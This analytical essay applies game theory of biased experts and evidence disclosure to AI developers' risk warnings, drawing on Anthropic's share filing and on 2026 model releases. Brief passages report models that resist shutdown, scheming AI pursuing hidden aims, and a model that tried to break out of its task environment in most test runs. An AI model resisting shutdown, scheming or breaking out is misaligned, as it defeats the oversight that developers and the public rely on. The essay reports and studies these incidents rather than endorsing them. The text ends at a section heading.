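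A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a document describing its business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October 2026 and is probably the fullest official account of the company's interests. According to the filing, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit, and against the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, generally chooses a majority of the directors. The seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders.

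These facts help an outsider see who controls the company, but they don't settle whether it leans toward alarm. Stockholders might want lighter rules so the company can sell more, while trustees chosen partly for their knowledge of AI safety might want stricter ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi argues that the founders will largely run the company and, with the employees, can overrule the trust. If he is right, the founders' views matter more than the trustees', and no filing can establish what the founders' views are.

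The filing gives evidence of the company's financial interests in both directions. The company has advocated rules that could raise its own costs, restrict its products and slow its growth, according to passages quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026). It also expects to keep making political contributions. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its positions might bring investigations, selective enforcement of rules or worse treatment in government contracts. These statements suggest that sounding the alarm can hurt the company. On the other side, the Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, counted about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which the company can't cancel. These commitments give it a strong reason to keep its models on the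 market.

However, this part of the filing is a poor guide to which way Anthropic's interests lean overall, because it lists only risks to investors. If strict rules would hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, that would be an advantage, which a section about risks wouldn't be expected to cover. The filing therefore doesn't rule out critics' suspicion that the company wants regulation to protect it from competition. Lansing, one of those critics, cites the company's opposition to California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 and its endorsement of the weaker SB 53. She thinks it wants to keep control of regulation.

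The filing's danger warnings can also be read in opposite ways. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* stressed how much of the 335-page document covers risk, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that resist shutdown and models that copy their flaws into their successors. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies going public commonly list a great many risks. Thezvi, by contrast, concluded that the company plays the danger down quite a lot, mentions extinction only briefly and tries to sound as much like a normal business as possible. A company can be sued for false statements in such a document, so these warnings aren't pure cheap talk. But it has reason to list many risks, because it can also be sued for leaving one out, and to describe them mildly, because it wants to sell shares.

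Lobbying registers reveal less about a developer's interests. American companies that lobby the federal government must report every three months how much they spent and which issues and bills they lobbied on, but they don't have to say whether they supported or opposed a bill. A reader could therefore learn that a developer cared about an AI safety law without learning whether it was for or against it.

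California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, and New York's RAISE Act are mostly about safety. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's law takes a similar approach. Neither law is designed to show the public whether a company would gain from a stricter response to its warnings.

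Li and Madarász's argument against disclosure applies to the company's interests, not to facts of this kind about its models. If the public learns only which way a developer is biased, it still has to rely on the developer's word about the danger, and the developer now has to overcome the public's discounting of its claims. A safety report gives the public some information about the danger itself. Someone could therefore, without contradiction, oppose a rule that makes developers declare their interests and support one that makes them publish their test results.

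The share filing combines the two, but for investors' benefit. In a Fortune commentary, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing covers little of the risk to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus on those risks. A developer may be reluctant to write one. Anthropic warns in its filing that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny, and could place stricter requirements on it than on less transparent competitors. If that is so, a developer that publishes more than the law demands puts itself at a disadvantage, and a common requirement would at least make its rivals publish as much.

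## When the public has test evidence or a second developer's word

A developer that has tested its model may be able to publish the results instead of asking the public to take its word. Suppose it can withhold a result but can't fake one. The public then has to decide what silence means, and the answer depends on whether it knows the direction of the developer's bias. In the running example, a public that doesn't know the direction learns more from cheap talk but less from test results than one that does.

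### Silence from a developer with a known lean

Suppose an alarm-leaning developer with a lean of 0.1 has run a test that measures the danger level exactly. If it publishes the result, the public matches the precaution to the danger, which is 0.1 less precaution than the developer wants. Suppose also that the public initially responds to silence with a precaution of 0.5. The developer then prefers silence if the danger level is between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, for example, it wants a precaution of 0.5, which is what it gets by staying silent.

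The public can work out which developers keep quiet. If only those with danger levels between 0.3 and 0.5 do, their average is 0.4, so the public lowers its response to silence to 0.4. Developers between 0.2 and 0.4 now keep quiet, and the public lowers its response again, to 0.3. The response keeps falling, to 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, until the public takes silence to mean that the model is harmless. A developer whose model is at all dangerous then does better to publish, so the public learns every result.

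Economists call this unravelling. The argument goes back to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) starts from it and proves that the public only needs to know the direction of the bias. If the public knows that the developer leans toward alarm, it learns the exact danger level however large the bias is, even though a developer with a known bias of 0.3 could convey nothing by cheap talk. For a developer that leans toward reassurance, the scale is reversed, and the public takes silence to mean the highest danger level.

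The argument requires the public to be sure that the developer has a result. If the developer may not have run the test, it can withhold a result without the public knowing that it has one, as in Li and Liu's model.

### Silence from a developer that may lean either way

If the developer is equally likely to have a lean of 0.1 or −0.1, the unravelling never starts. The two kinds of developer hide results on opposite sides of 0.5, so the public has no reason to change its response to silence. The developer stays silent one time in five, and the public's expected loss is 0.0027.

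Silence has no fixed meaning in this game. If the public responded to it with 0.7, an alarm-leaning developer would hide levels from 0.5 to 0.7 and a reassurance-leaning one would hide levels from 0.7 to 0.9. Together, the hidden levels would average 0.7, which matches the public's response. Any response from 0.2 to 0.8 works in the same way. An unpublished test could therefore be a bad sign or a good one, depending on what people have come to expect.

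If the developer is more likely to lean toward alarm, silence more often hides a result below the public's response, so the response falls. It stops falling when the bottom of the scale cuts off part of the range that an alarm-leaning developer would hide. If p is the probability that the developer leans toward alarm, and p is above one half, then

response to silence = 0.2 × √[(1 − p)/p].

The table compares the resulting losses with the lowest ones the public can reach through cheap talk.

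| Odds of alarm to reassurance | Response to silence | Expected loss with a test the developer may withhold | Lowest expected loss with cheap talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | anything from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.0027 | 0.0087 |
| 60:40 | 0.163 | 0.0019 | 0.0131 |
| 80:20 | 0.100 | 0.0008 | 0.0217 |
| 100:0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0308 |

As the public becomes surer of the direction of the developer's bias, its loss from cheap talk more than triples, while its loss from withheld test results falls to zero. Anyone deciding whether to investigate a developer's motives should therefore first find out whether the developer has test results to show or only opinions.

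In the third chapter of the MIT doctoral thesis *Essays on Communication and Signaling*, Gao (2024) proves a more general version of this result. In the model, a sender has one piece of evidence and either passes it on or withholds it. The receiver doesn't know how the sender's preferences differ from its own. If those preferences could be sufficiently opposed, the sender sometimes withholds evidence that would raise the receiver's choice and sometimes evidence that would lower it, so the receiver can't tell from silence which kind is being withheld. Almost every kind of sender withholds evidence in some cases, even if the receiver is certain that the sender has evidence.

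Gao also identifies which evidence the sender withholds when the sender and the receiver are equally sensitive to the facts. In the running example, the developer hides results that go slightly against its lean and publishes those that call for a response far from the public's response to silence. The developer and the public agree that major findings should be disclosed, so the developer hides only minor ones.

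The pattern reverses if the receiver reacts much more strongly than the sender would like. In Gao's example, a journalist has information about how much a government should spend, and a follower is deciding which policy to support. If the follower's preferred policy shifts more than twice as much with the facts as the journalist's does, the journalist publishes only mild evidence for the side they favour. Strong evidence would move the follower too far, so only journalists with extreme views publish it.

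An AI developer could be in either position. A developer that wants slightly more precaution than the public at every danger level would publish a catastrophic result if people took silence to mean moderate danger. But a developer that wants some publicity for its model's power, and fears that a government will halt its releases, might publish a mildly worrying result and withhold a grave one, the kind the public most needs.

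### When the developer can publish only part of a result

Mezzetti's expert has more freedom than Gao's and can publish any range that contains the truth, from the exact figure to the whole scale. Mezzetti thinks the direction of an expert's bias is often unclear. A biotechnology firm, for instance, may want to publish early research to attract funding, or hold it back to slow down imitators.

In the running example, an alarm-leaning developer that knows the danger is 0.5 and a reassurance-leaning one that knows it is 0.7 could both truthfully announce that the danger is between 0.5 and 0.7. The public responds with the midpoint, 0.6, which is exactly the precaution each developer wants. Mezzetti calls this full manipulation. He proves that when the direction of bias is uncertain, some experts always achieve it, and that full disclosure is never an equilibrium.

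The public's average squared error over the middle of the scale would then be 0.01, the same as when a developer names the precaution it wants without any evidence. So test results that a developer may blur can be no more informative than cheap talk. The smaller losses in the table also assume that a developer says nothing else when it withholds a result. If it could still name the precaution it wanted, the error could again be 0.01.

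Mezzetti calculates how the average bias and its spread affect the public and the developer. The next table applies his formulas to three equally wide ranges of possible biases, with every bias in a range equally likely. He simplifies the calculation by using a danger scale with no endpoints. A miss is the distance between the precaution taken and the one that the public or the developer wants.

| Possible leans | Public's average miss | Developer's average miss | Developers that get exactly what they want |
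|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 100% |
| −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 29% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0% |

The public does best with the developer that is most biased on average, because the public is then surest which way the developer leans. Li and Madarász found that when the expert can only talk, revealing a bias of uncertain direction hurts both the expert and the decision maker. In Mezzetti's model, revealing the bias helps the decision maker and hurts the expert.

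He concludes that experts should keep a "poker face". As a suggestive example, he cites the American government's choice of Colin Powell to present evidence about Iraqi weapons to the United Nations in 2003. Powell had a reputation as a moderate, so his audience was less sure he would select evidence in favour of war than it would have been with Dick Cheney or Donald Rumsfeld.

Mezzetti mentions a remedy from medicine, where editors of several top journals decided to reject drug research sponsored by pharmaceutical companies unless the researchers had registered it in a public database from the start. A similar register of danger tests would stop a developer from pretending that it had never run a test. But the public in these examples already knows that the test exists, so a rule would also have to make the developer publish the exact result.

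### Averaging two developers' reports

If the public suspects that one developer is biased, it might ask another and average their answers. Suppose both developers know how dangerous a model is. Each has a bias of 0.1 that is equally likely to be toward alarm or reassurance, independently of the other's, and only that developer knows the direction. If each named the precaution it wanted, the average would be exactly right half the time and wrong by 0.1 the other half. The mean squared error in the middle of the scale would be 0.005, half as much as with one developer.

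But each report now has only half the weight. At a danger level of 0.5, an alarm-leaning developer wants a precaution of 0.6. It doesn't know how the other developer leans, so it expects the other's report to be 0.5 on average. To bring the expected average of the two reports up to 0.6, it has to report 0.7. Both developers double their exaggeration, so the average is wrong by 0.2 half the time, when they lean the same way. The mean squared error rises to 0.02, so the public would do better to ignore one developer and grant the other's request.

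If the developers know that they lean in opposite directions, the exaggeration goes beyond double. At a danger level of 0.5, they first report 0.6 and 0.4. Each then tries to cancel the other's exaggeration, so they report 0.8 and 0.2, and then 1 and 0. At a danger level of 0.3, they end up at 0.8 and 0. The reassurance-leaning developer can't report below 0, so the average is 0.4, which is what the alarm-leaning developer wanted. A public that understood this would infer 0.3 instead of averaging, and the developers would have to change their reports again.

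In Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb, *A delegation-based theory of expertise*, the decision maker must adopt one of two experts' proposals instead of averaging them. The experts may still exaggerate, because each considers what the other's proposal is likely to reveal and how the decision maker will choose. But a second expert can help the decision maker, even when both experts have the same bias.

### Using one developer to check another

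If both developers know the exact danger level, the public can do better than averaging their reports. It could question them separately and believe them if their answers match. If the answers differ, it could set its precaution at whichever end of the scale is further from what they said. For example, if an alarm-leaning developer reported 0.6 and the other reported 0.5, the public would set its precaution at 0. Both developers would therefore rather tell the truth, and the public would lose nothing.

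This is an equilibrium, but it depends on an absurd threat. Nobody would treat a model as harmless because two companies had rated its danger at 0.5 and 0.6. Two honest laboratories would also rarely get identical results. Still, the example shows why it can help to question developers before either has heard the other's answer.

Ming Li, who also studied the single expert with a bias of unknown direction, compares ways of consulting two experts in *Advice from Multiple Experts* (2011). Both experts know the facts perfectly, and each has private information about its own bias. Two experts are better than one in his example. The decision maker learns most when they speak at the same time, less when they speak in turn, and least when the second can only block or pass on the first one's message. With some preferences, though, both other arrangements work better than speaking at the same time.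 Li's short earlier paper, *Two (talking) heads are not better than one* (2008), describes a case in which a second expert doesn't help because the possibility of partisan bickering makes communication worse.

How much a second expert adds also depends on whether the two share a bias. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies two perfectly informed experts and finds that consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction. When the experts speak in turn, consulting both always helps if their biases are opposed.

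Developers that depend on the same investors may well be biased in the same direction. If the stock market rewards talk of powerful and dangerous systems, OpenAI and Anthropic have the same reason to exaggerate the danger before their share sales, so their agreement that a model is dangerous is weak evidence that it is. In theory, the public would learn more from a company with opposing interests, such as one that sells open-weight models. But that company usually can't test a competitor's model before release, so it may not know how dangerous the model is.

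Minozzi and Woon (2019), in *The limited value of a second opinion*, ran a laboratory experiment that varied the number of advisers, the size of their biases and whether those biases pointed the same way. The advisers' messages changed with the conditions, but decision makers did no better with two opinions than with one, even when the advisers' biases were opposed.

### When each developer knows only part of the truth

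Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, considers two experts who each have incomplete information. Each expert's bias may be moderate or extreme, and only that expert knows which. Karakoç finds that a decision maker who worries enough about extremely biased experts may do better to consult only one.

*On the bright side of correlation information transmission* (Battaggion and Karakoç, 2022), a related paper, helps explain why. In its model, each expert sees a signal of 0 or 1, which here can stand for a reassuring or a worrying test result. The probability of a worrying result equals the danger level. If the public hears from one honest developer, it sets its response at 1/3 after a reassuring result and 2/3 after a worrying one.

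A developer with a lean of 0.1 that gets a reassuring result expects a danger level of about 0.33, so it wants a precaution of about 0.43. Lying would raise the precaution to 0.67, which is much too high, so it tells the truth. Economists call this deterrent the overshooting effect. With a second developer, one lie moves the precaution by 1/4 instead of 1/3, so lying becomes more tempting. The temptation grows if the two developers are likely to have drawn on the same evidence, because a second matching report then adds less.

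The table gives the largest lean at which a developer stays honest. The rows for two developers follow from Battaggion and Karakoç's formulas, and the same method gives the other rows.

| Whom the public hears from | Largest lean at which the developer tells the truth |
|---|---|
| One developer | 0.167 |
| Two developers with independent evidence | 0.125 |
| Two developers that nearly always share the same evidence | about 0.083 |
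| One developer from a population in which half always warn | 0.111 |

In the two-developer case, a developer with a lean of 0.1 stops telling the truth once the chance of shared evidence exceeds one half. AI companies that use the same public benchmarks could easily pass that point.

The last row shows how extreme developers affect moderate ones. If half of all developers warn whatever they find, the public responds to a warning with only 0.56. A false warning is then less likely to overshoot, so a moderate developer is more tempted to give one. However, Battaggion and Karakoç find that shared evidence can help the decision maker when extreme experts are common and the evidence overlaps a great deal, because the overlap disciplines experts whose preferences are uncertain.

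Asking experts one after another can create a different problem when each consultation costs the decision maker something. *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, by Thordal-Le Quement, studies this case with experts who either have no bias or want the strongest possible response. A biased expert tries to sound unbiased so that the decision maker won't consult anyone else. As a result, the decision maker may be worse off when more experts are available, when experts are more trustworthy, or when consultations cost less.

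### Two developers that both have test results

A rival's evidence might also affect whether a developer publishes its own. Kartik, Lee and Suen analysed this in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (January 2026). In their model, each sender may have evidence about a yes-or-no question and can withhold it but not fake it. Everyone knows which answer each sender wants the decision maker to believe, and the senders may want the same answer or opposite ones.

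If a sender loses nothing by publishing or hiding evidence, it publishes the same evidence it would if it were the only sender. The other sender's evidence may later change the decision maker's mind, but each sender still wants its own evidence to create the most favourable impression it can.

The result changes if senders risk a penalty for hiding evidence, for example because a whistleblower may expose them. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of deaths and injuries. A sender then hides evidence only if it would gain more from the false impression than it would lose from the expected penalty. It expects other senders' evidence to move that impression back toward the truth, which reduces the gain from hiding, so each sender publishes more when there are more senders.

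If it costs more to publish evidence than to withhold it, each sender publishes less when there are more senders. A sender that is undecided about publishing has evidence more favourable to its case than its silence would suggest. But it expects the other senders' evidence to correct that impression anyway, so it may stay silent to avoid the cost. The decision maker can end up worse off with two senders than with one, even if the senders want opposite things.

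SB 53 makes it riskier for AI developers to conceal a serious safety incident, but publishing can attract the closer scrutiny that Anthropic's share filing describes. By Kartik and colleagues' reasoning, rival developers will encourage one another to publish only if the penalties for concealing outweigh those for publishing. Their model assumes that everyone knows the direction of each developer's bias, so it doesn't show what happens when the public is unsure of it.

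Developers with opposing aims can expose each other only if they hold similar evidence. A laboratory that has never run a particular danger test can't reveal the result its rival is hiding. Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee show in *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games* that a panel of experts with opposing aims is best only if the experts are likely enough to be informed at the same time.

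### When a rival has to believe the warning

Developers may also need to convince each other. If a test suggests that the next generation of AI could be catastrophic, one company can't remove the danger by stopping while another continues. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this problem with two competing laboratories. Each has a private early-warning system that can detect signs of a serious risk, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

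The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap", in which the laboratories carry on after the evidence would justify a change of course. Each fears losing its place in the race, so it waits for a higher level of risk than it should before acting. Suppose each laboratory would stop at a 5% risk of catastrophe if the other did too, but would stop alone only at 20%. If both detect a risk of 10%, both may carry on even though they would prefer to stop together, so even a compelling warning can fail to produce joint action.

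Selective sharing can also undermine trust in the evidence. A laboratory that wants its rival to slow down may share only its most frightening results. The rival expects this, so it may mistake a real warning for manipulation.

The rival in this model suspects the sender of inflating the risk, so it has little doubt about the direction of the bias. Unravelling, in which the rival assumes that any missing result was reassuring, doesn't solve the problem if the rival doesn't know how many tests the sender ran. It then can't tell how many reassuring results are missing, and so how much to discount the frightening ones.

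According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is almost able to verify the evidence independently. The paper also uses the model to assess how well current early-warning systems would resist manipulation, and it proposes a simple way to score warnings. The scoring method is based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

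Verification may come late, though. If a laboratory needs a comparable model to repeat a rival's danger test, it can confirm the warning only after building a model that is about as dangerous.

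## The danger levels that developers announced in 2026

Several developers rate their own models on published scales with very few steps. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers a model's ability to help people make biological or chemical weapons, to carry out cyberattacks and to improve AI itself. In each area a model can reach one of two levels, High or Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI has to secure a High model before release and a Critical model during development. A model below High gets no label, so the public hears one of three things about each area. The original framework of December 2023 had four grades, from low to critical.

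Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also gives two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.) A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help expert teams with moderate resources make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic has a further threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, and it describes the remaining risk in each area in terms such as "low" and "very low". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also sets only one or two "critical capability levels" in each area.

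These levels describe what a model can do, while the danger level in the running example describes how much precaution a model warrants. A powerful model with good safeguards may warrant less precaution than a weaker one without them. A developer therefore announces both how capable its model is and how much risk remains, and one announcement can sound alarming while the other sounds reassuring.

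### Claude Mythos Preview in April

Anthropic issued both a warning and a reassurance when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release on 7 April. It said it withheld the model because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In the same document, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low". It judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be very low but not negligible, and the risk from new ones to be low, with substantial uncertainty. It also judged the risk from misalignment, meaning that the model might act against its makers' intentions, to be very low but higher than for earlier models.

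Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 and found it hard to be confident about CB-1, but applied the CB-1 safeguards. Its evidence was more detailed than those labels. More than a dozen experts rated how much the model would help someone plan an attack, on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic had decided that a median rating of 2 would be a meaningful sign of CB-1, and that CB-2 would be plausible if at least a third of the experts gave a 4. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4. In another test, biologists using the model wrote a laboratory protocol with an average of 4.3 critical errors, while those using the previous model averaged 6.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

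An alarm-leaning developer could have announced that Mythos Preview passed the CB-2 weapons threshold. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading of its definition, Mythos Preview and many other models already give significant help to the groups in question, because they make their members more productive in general. It rejected that reading as irrelevant to the risks it had in mind and said it would probably rewrite the definition. Anthropic also held the model back, although its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, didn't require this. A reassurance-leaning developer could have sold the model with safeguards.

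By holding the model back, Anthropic gave up whatever it would have earned from general sales in the meantime. The decision also drew a great deal of attention, which sceptics suspected was its purpose. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won't Be Released* called an earlier leak about the model a "de facto advertisement" and recalled OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, when three of Anthropic's founders still worked at OpenAI. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". His reasons were that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that the software industry needed time to prepare.

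Willison relied on Anthropic's account of those flaws, but the companies that own the software can check the ones reported to them, so to that extent the claim about cyberattacks wasn't cheap talk. A confirmed flaw shows that the model can find flaws, but not that withholding the model was the right response. The claims about weapons are harder to check because nobody can safely test them in full. Government bodies and other outside groups examined the model in several areas, including cyberattacks and weapons, but Anthropic combined their findings with its own, so the verdict that risks remain low is Anthropic's.

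### GPT-6 Astra in August and September

OpenAI prepared for danger levels before it was sure that its models had reached them. In December 2025 it was planning as though every new model could reach the High danger level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High.

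On 7 August OpenAI went further, saying in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

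On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra was Critical. Astra had scored perfectly on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test it also found two unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers. In separate trials led by experts, Astra found and exploited further unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

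The announcement was also reassuring. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model and reported a test modelled on the July break-in at Hugging Face. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs instead of doing its task, while Astra never tried. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release, and it launched the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) begins by calling Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed, and the next sentence calls it the first to reach Critical.

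In August, an alarm-leaning developer could have called Astra Critical at once, and a reassurance-leaning one could have kept calling it High until the tests were complete. OpenAI chose a middle course. In September, an alarm-leaning developer could have refused to release the model at all. A reassurance-leaning one could have pointed out that the definition requires success against "many" systems, while the expert trials OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI chose the higher rating and a quick release.

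The rating had drawbacks for OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release and initially restricted the model's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI also warned customers that the new safeguards might flag legitimate work by mistake. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that this could slow or stop tasks unrelated to security. But some of the delay would probably have happened anyway. OpenAI had paused certain training for two weeks after the break-in, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the break-in and Astra's possible rating as reasons for stronger safeguards.

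Thickstun, the Cornell critic who regards OpenAI's warnings as a sales pitch, could cite the opening of the launch statement as an example. A defender could reply that advertisers don't usually warn customers that a product will interrupt their work. Both would be relying mainly on OpenAI's own evidence. In August the company had promised that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities, but the September announcement named no outside body that had confirmed the rating. Outsiders can check the alarming part more easily than the reassuring part. The software's maintainers can confirm the two new flaws, while the evidence of Astra's good behaviour depends on how OpenAI designs its tests. OpenAI (2026) revised some of its alignment tests within three weeks of the launch and added Astra's new results to the system card.

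### Claude Opus 5.5 in September

Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for slower development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model treats it as CB-1 but not CB-2, because it shared several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below CB-2. According to the card, Anthropic's measurements did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research. The card rates the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as "low".

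The "low" rating was a warning, although it sounds reassuring, because the previous rating was "very low". In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had given that earlier rating to the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model, and reported no new concerns about Opus 5. An August risk report changed the rating to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents. A reader who saw only the September card would have missed the warning because, as in the cheap-talk model, the word meant something only to people who knew how the company had used such words before.

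A developer that leaned towards reassurance could have cited good test results to justify going back to "very low". *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did better than any other model the company had tested on its most comprehensive automated test of behaviour. But Anthropic also reported that, without the extra safeguards it applies in normal use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models in one comparison. A developer that leaned towards alarm could have said that it couldn't rule out CB-2 or a doubling of its research pace.

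Anthropic gave up less with this announcement than with the one in April, since it released Opus 5.5 to everyone and charged less for it than for Opus 5. Still, the safeguards made the product less useful to some customers. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reported that most cybersecurity tasks go to an older model, and that organisations whose biological research triggers the safeguards have to apply for access.

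METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. It had access for ten working days and used five tasks to judge whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic wrote that the results of outside testing matched its own conclusion on this question. But METR (2026) said it had not set out to check whether the model crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds and had not assessed the model's alignment. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The test therefore supports one of the card's conclusions but has no bearing on CB-2 or the word "low".

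Other critics object to how Anthropic reaches its verdicts. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, calls the launch page for Opus 5.5 clear and specific but complains that nobody outside the company can check its figures. His complaint is about performance figures, but it applies to danger too. Thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, dislikes that models now do so well on autonomy tests that Anthropic has to go "on vibes". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about an earlier model, calls the card thorough and honest about its limits but argues that some of its reassuring conclusions depend on tests that the card's own findings cast doubt on. These critics suspect Anthropic of too much reassurance, whereas Gizmodo suspected it of too much alarm in April.

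### A second look at the research threshold

Six weeks later METR published a much deeper investigation of how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR had worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty.

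Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the investigation and Anthropic's policy that the company had apparently already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes her (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its own successors).

Her reading doesn't prove that the September card was wrong, because METR's estimate describes October and includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. The answer also depends on how much of the speed-up is attributed to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times, which is short of a doubling. At the top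 of the range, it would be about 2.4 times. A company could therefore choose whichever figure put it on the side of the threshold it preferred, and either would be consistent with the evidence.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. In the same reply, which ETV Bharat printed in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands against its own policy. Both reasons for withholding the evidence would apply whether Anthropic stood to gain from alarm or from reassurance.

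### Other reasons for having few levels

Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts that a biased developer will send coarse messages, and the published scales are coarse. But an unbiased developer would also have reasons to use only a few levels.

One reason is that danger tests are imprecise. Suppose an unbiased developer's best estimate is typically wrong by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The public's expected loss would be about 0.040 if the developer published its exact estimate, about 0.043 if it announced only which of five equal levels the estimate fell in, and about 0.049 if it used three equal levels. Finer ratings would add little information and would give a false impression of accuracy. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that its judgements increasingly depend on subjective impressions, because the model does too well on many of the tests with objective scores.

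Another explanation is that a developer needs only as many levels as it has sets of safeguards. OpenAI's two levels match two sets of duties. Once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to find out exactly how dangerous the model is. Anthropic says it may analyse a threshold in less detail if it already has the protections the threshold requires. That would explain why it remained vague about CB-1 between April and September.

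Developers also write the thresholds before they know how dangerous the next model will be, so they can't tailor a definition to that model's results. This makes the scale less suspect than wording that an executive chooses at the time of an announcement. But the developer still decides what "significant help" or "many" means, and it can rewrite the rule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on new thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. A rewrite may correct a badly drafted rule, as Anthropic said in April that it wanted to do, or move a cut-off to suit the company, and the change alone doesn't show which.

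The number of levels is therefore poor evidence of a developer's bias. If bias were the reason for having so few levels, developers with different biases should have different numbers of them, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use about two per area. Three messages (no label, High and Critical) are also consistent with several versions of the model. A developer with a known bias of less than 1/12 can convey three, and so can one with a larger bias in an unknown direction.

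The position of Anthropic's levels on the scale of danger probably does not show which way it leans. In the running example, a developer known to lean toward alarm makes its finest distinctions among mild dangers, and one known to lean toward reassurance makes them among severe ones. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds distinguish between severe abilities, while its phrases "very low", "very low but not negligible" and "low" distinguish between mild risks. If both sets were equilibrium messages, they would imply opposite leans. More likely, the thresholds exist to trigger safeguards against severe harm, and the phrases describe the risk that remains once the safeguards are working.

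### What a costly warning conveys

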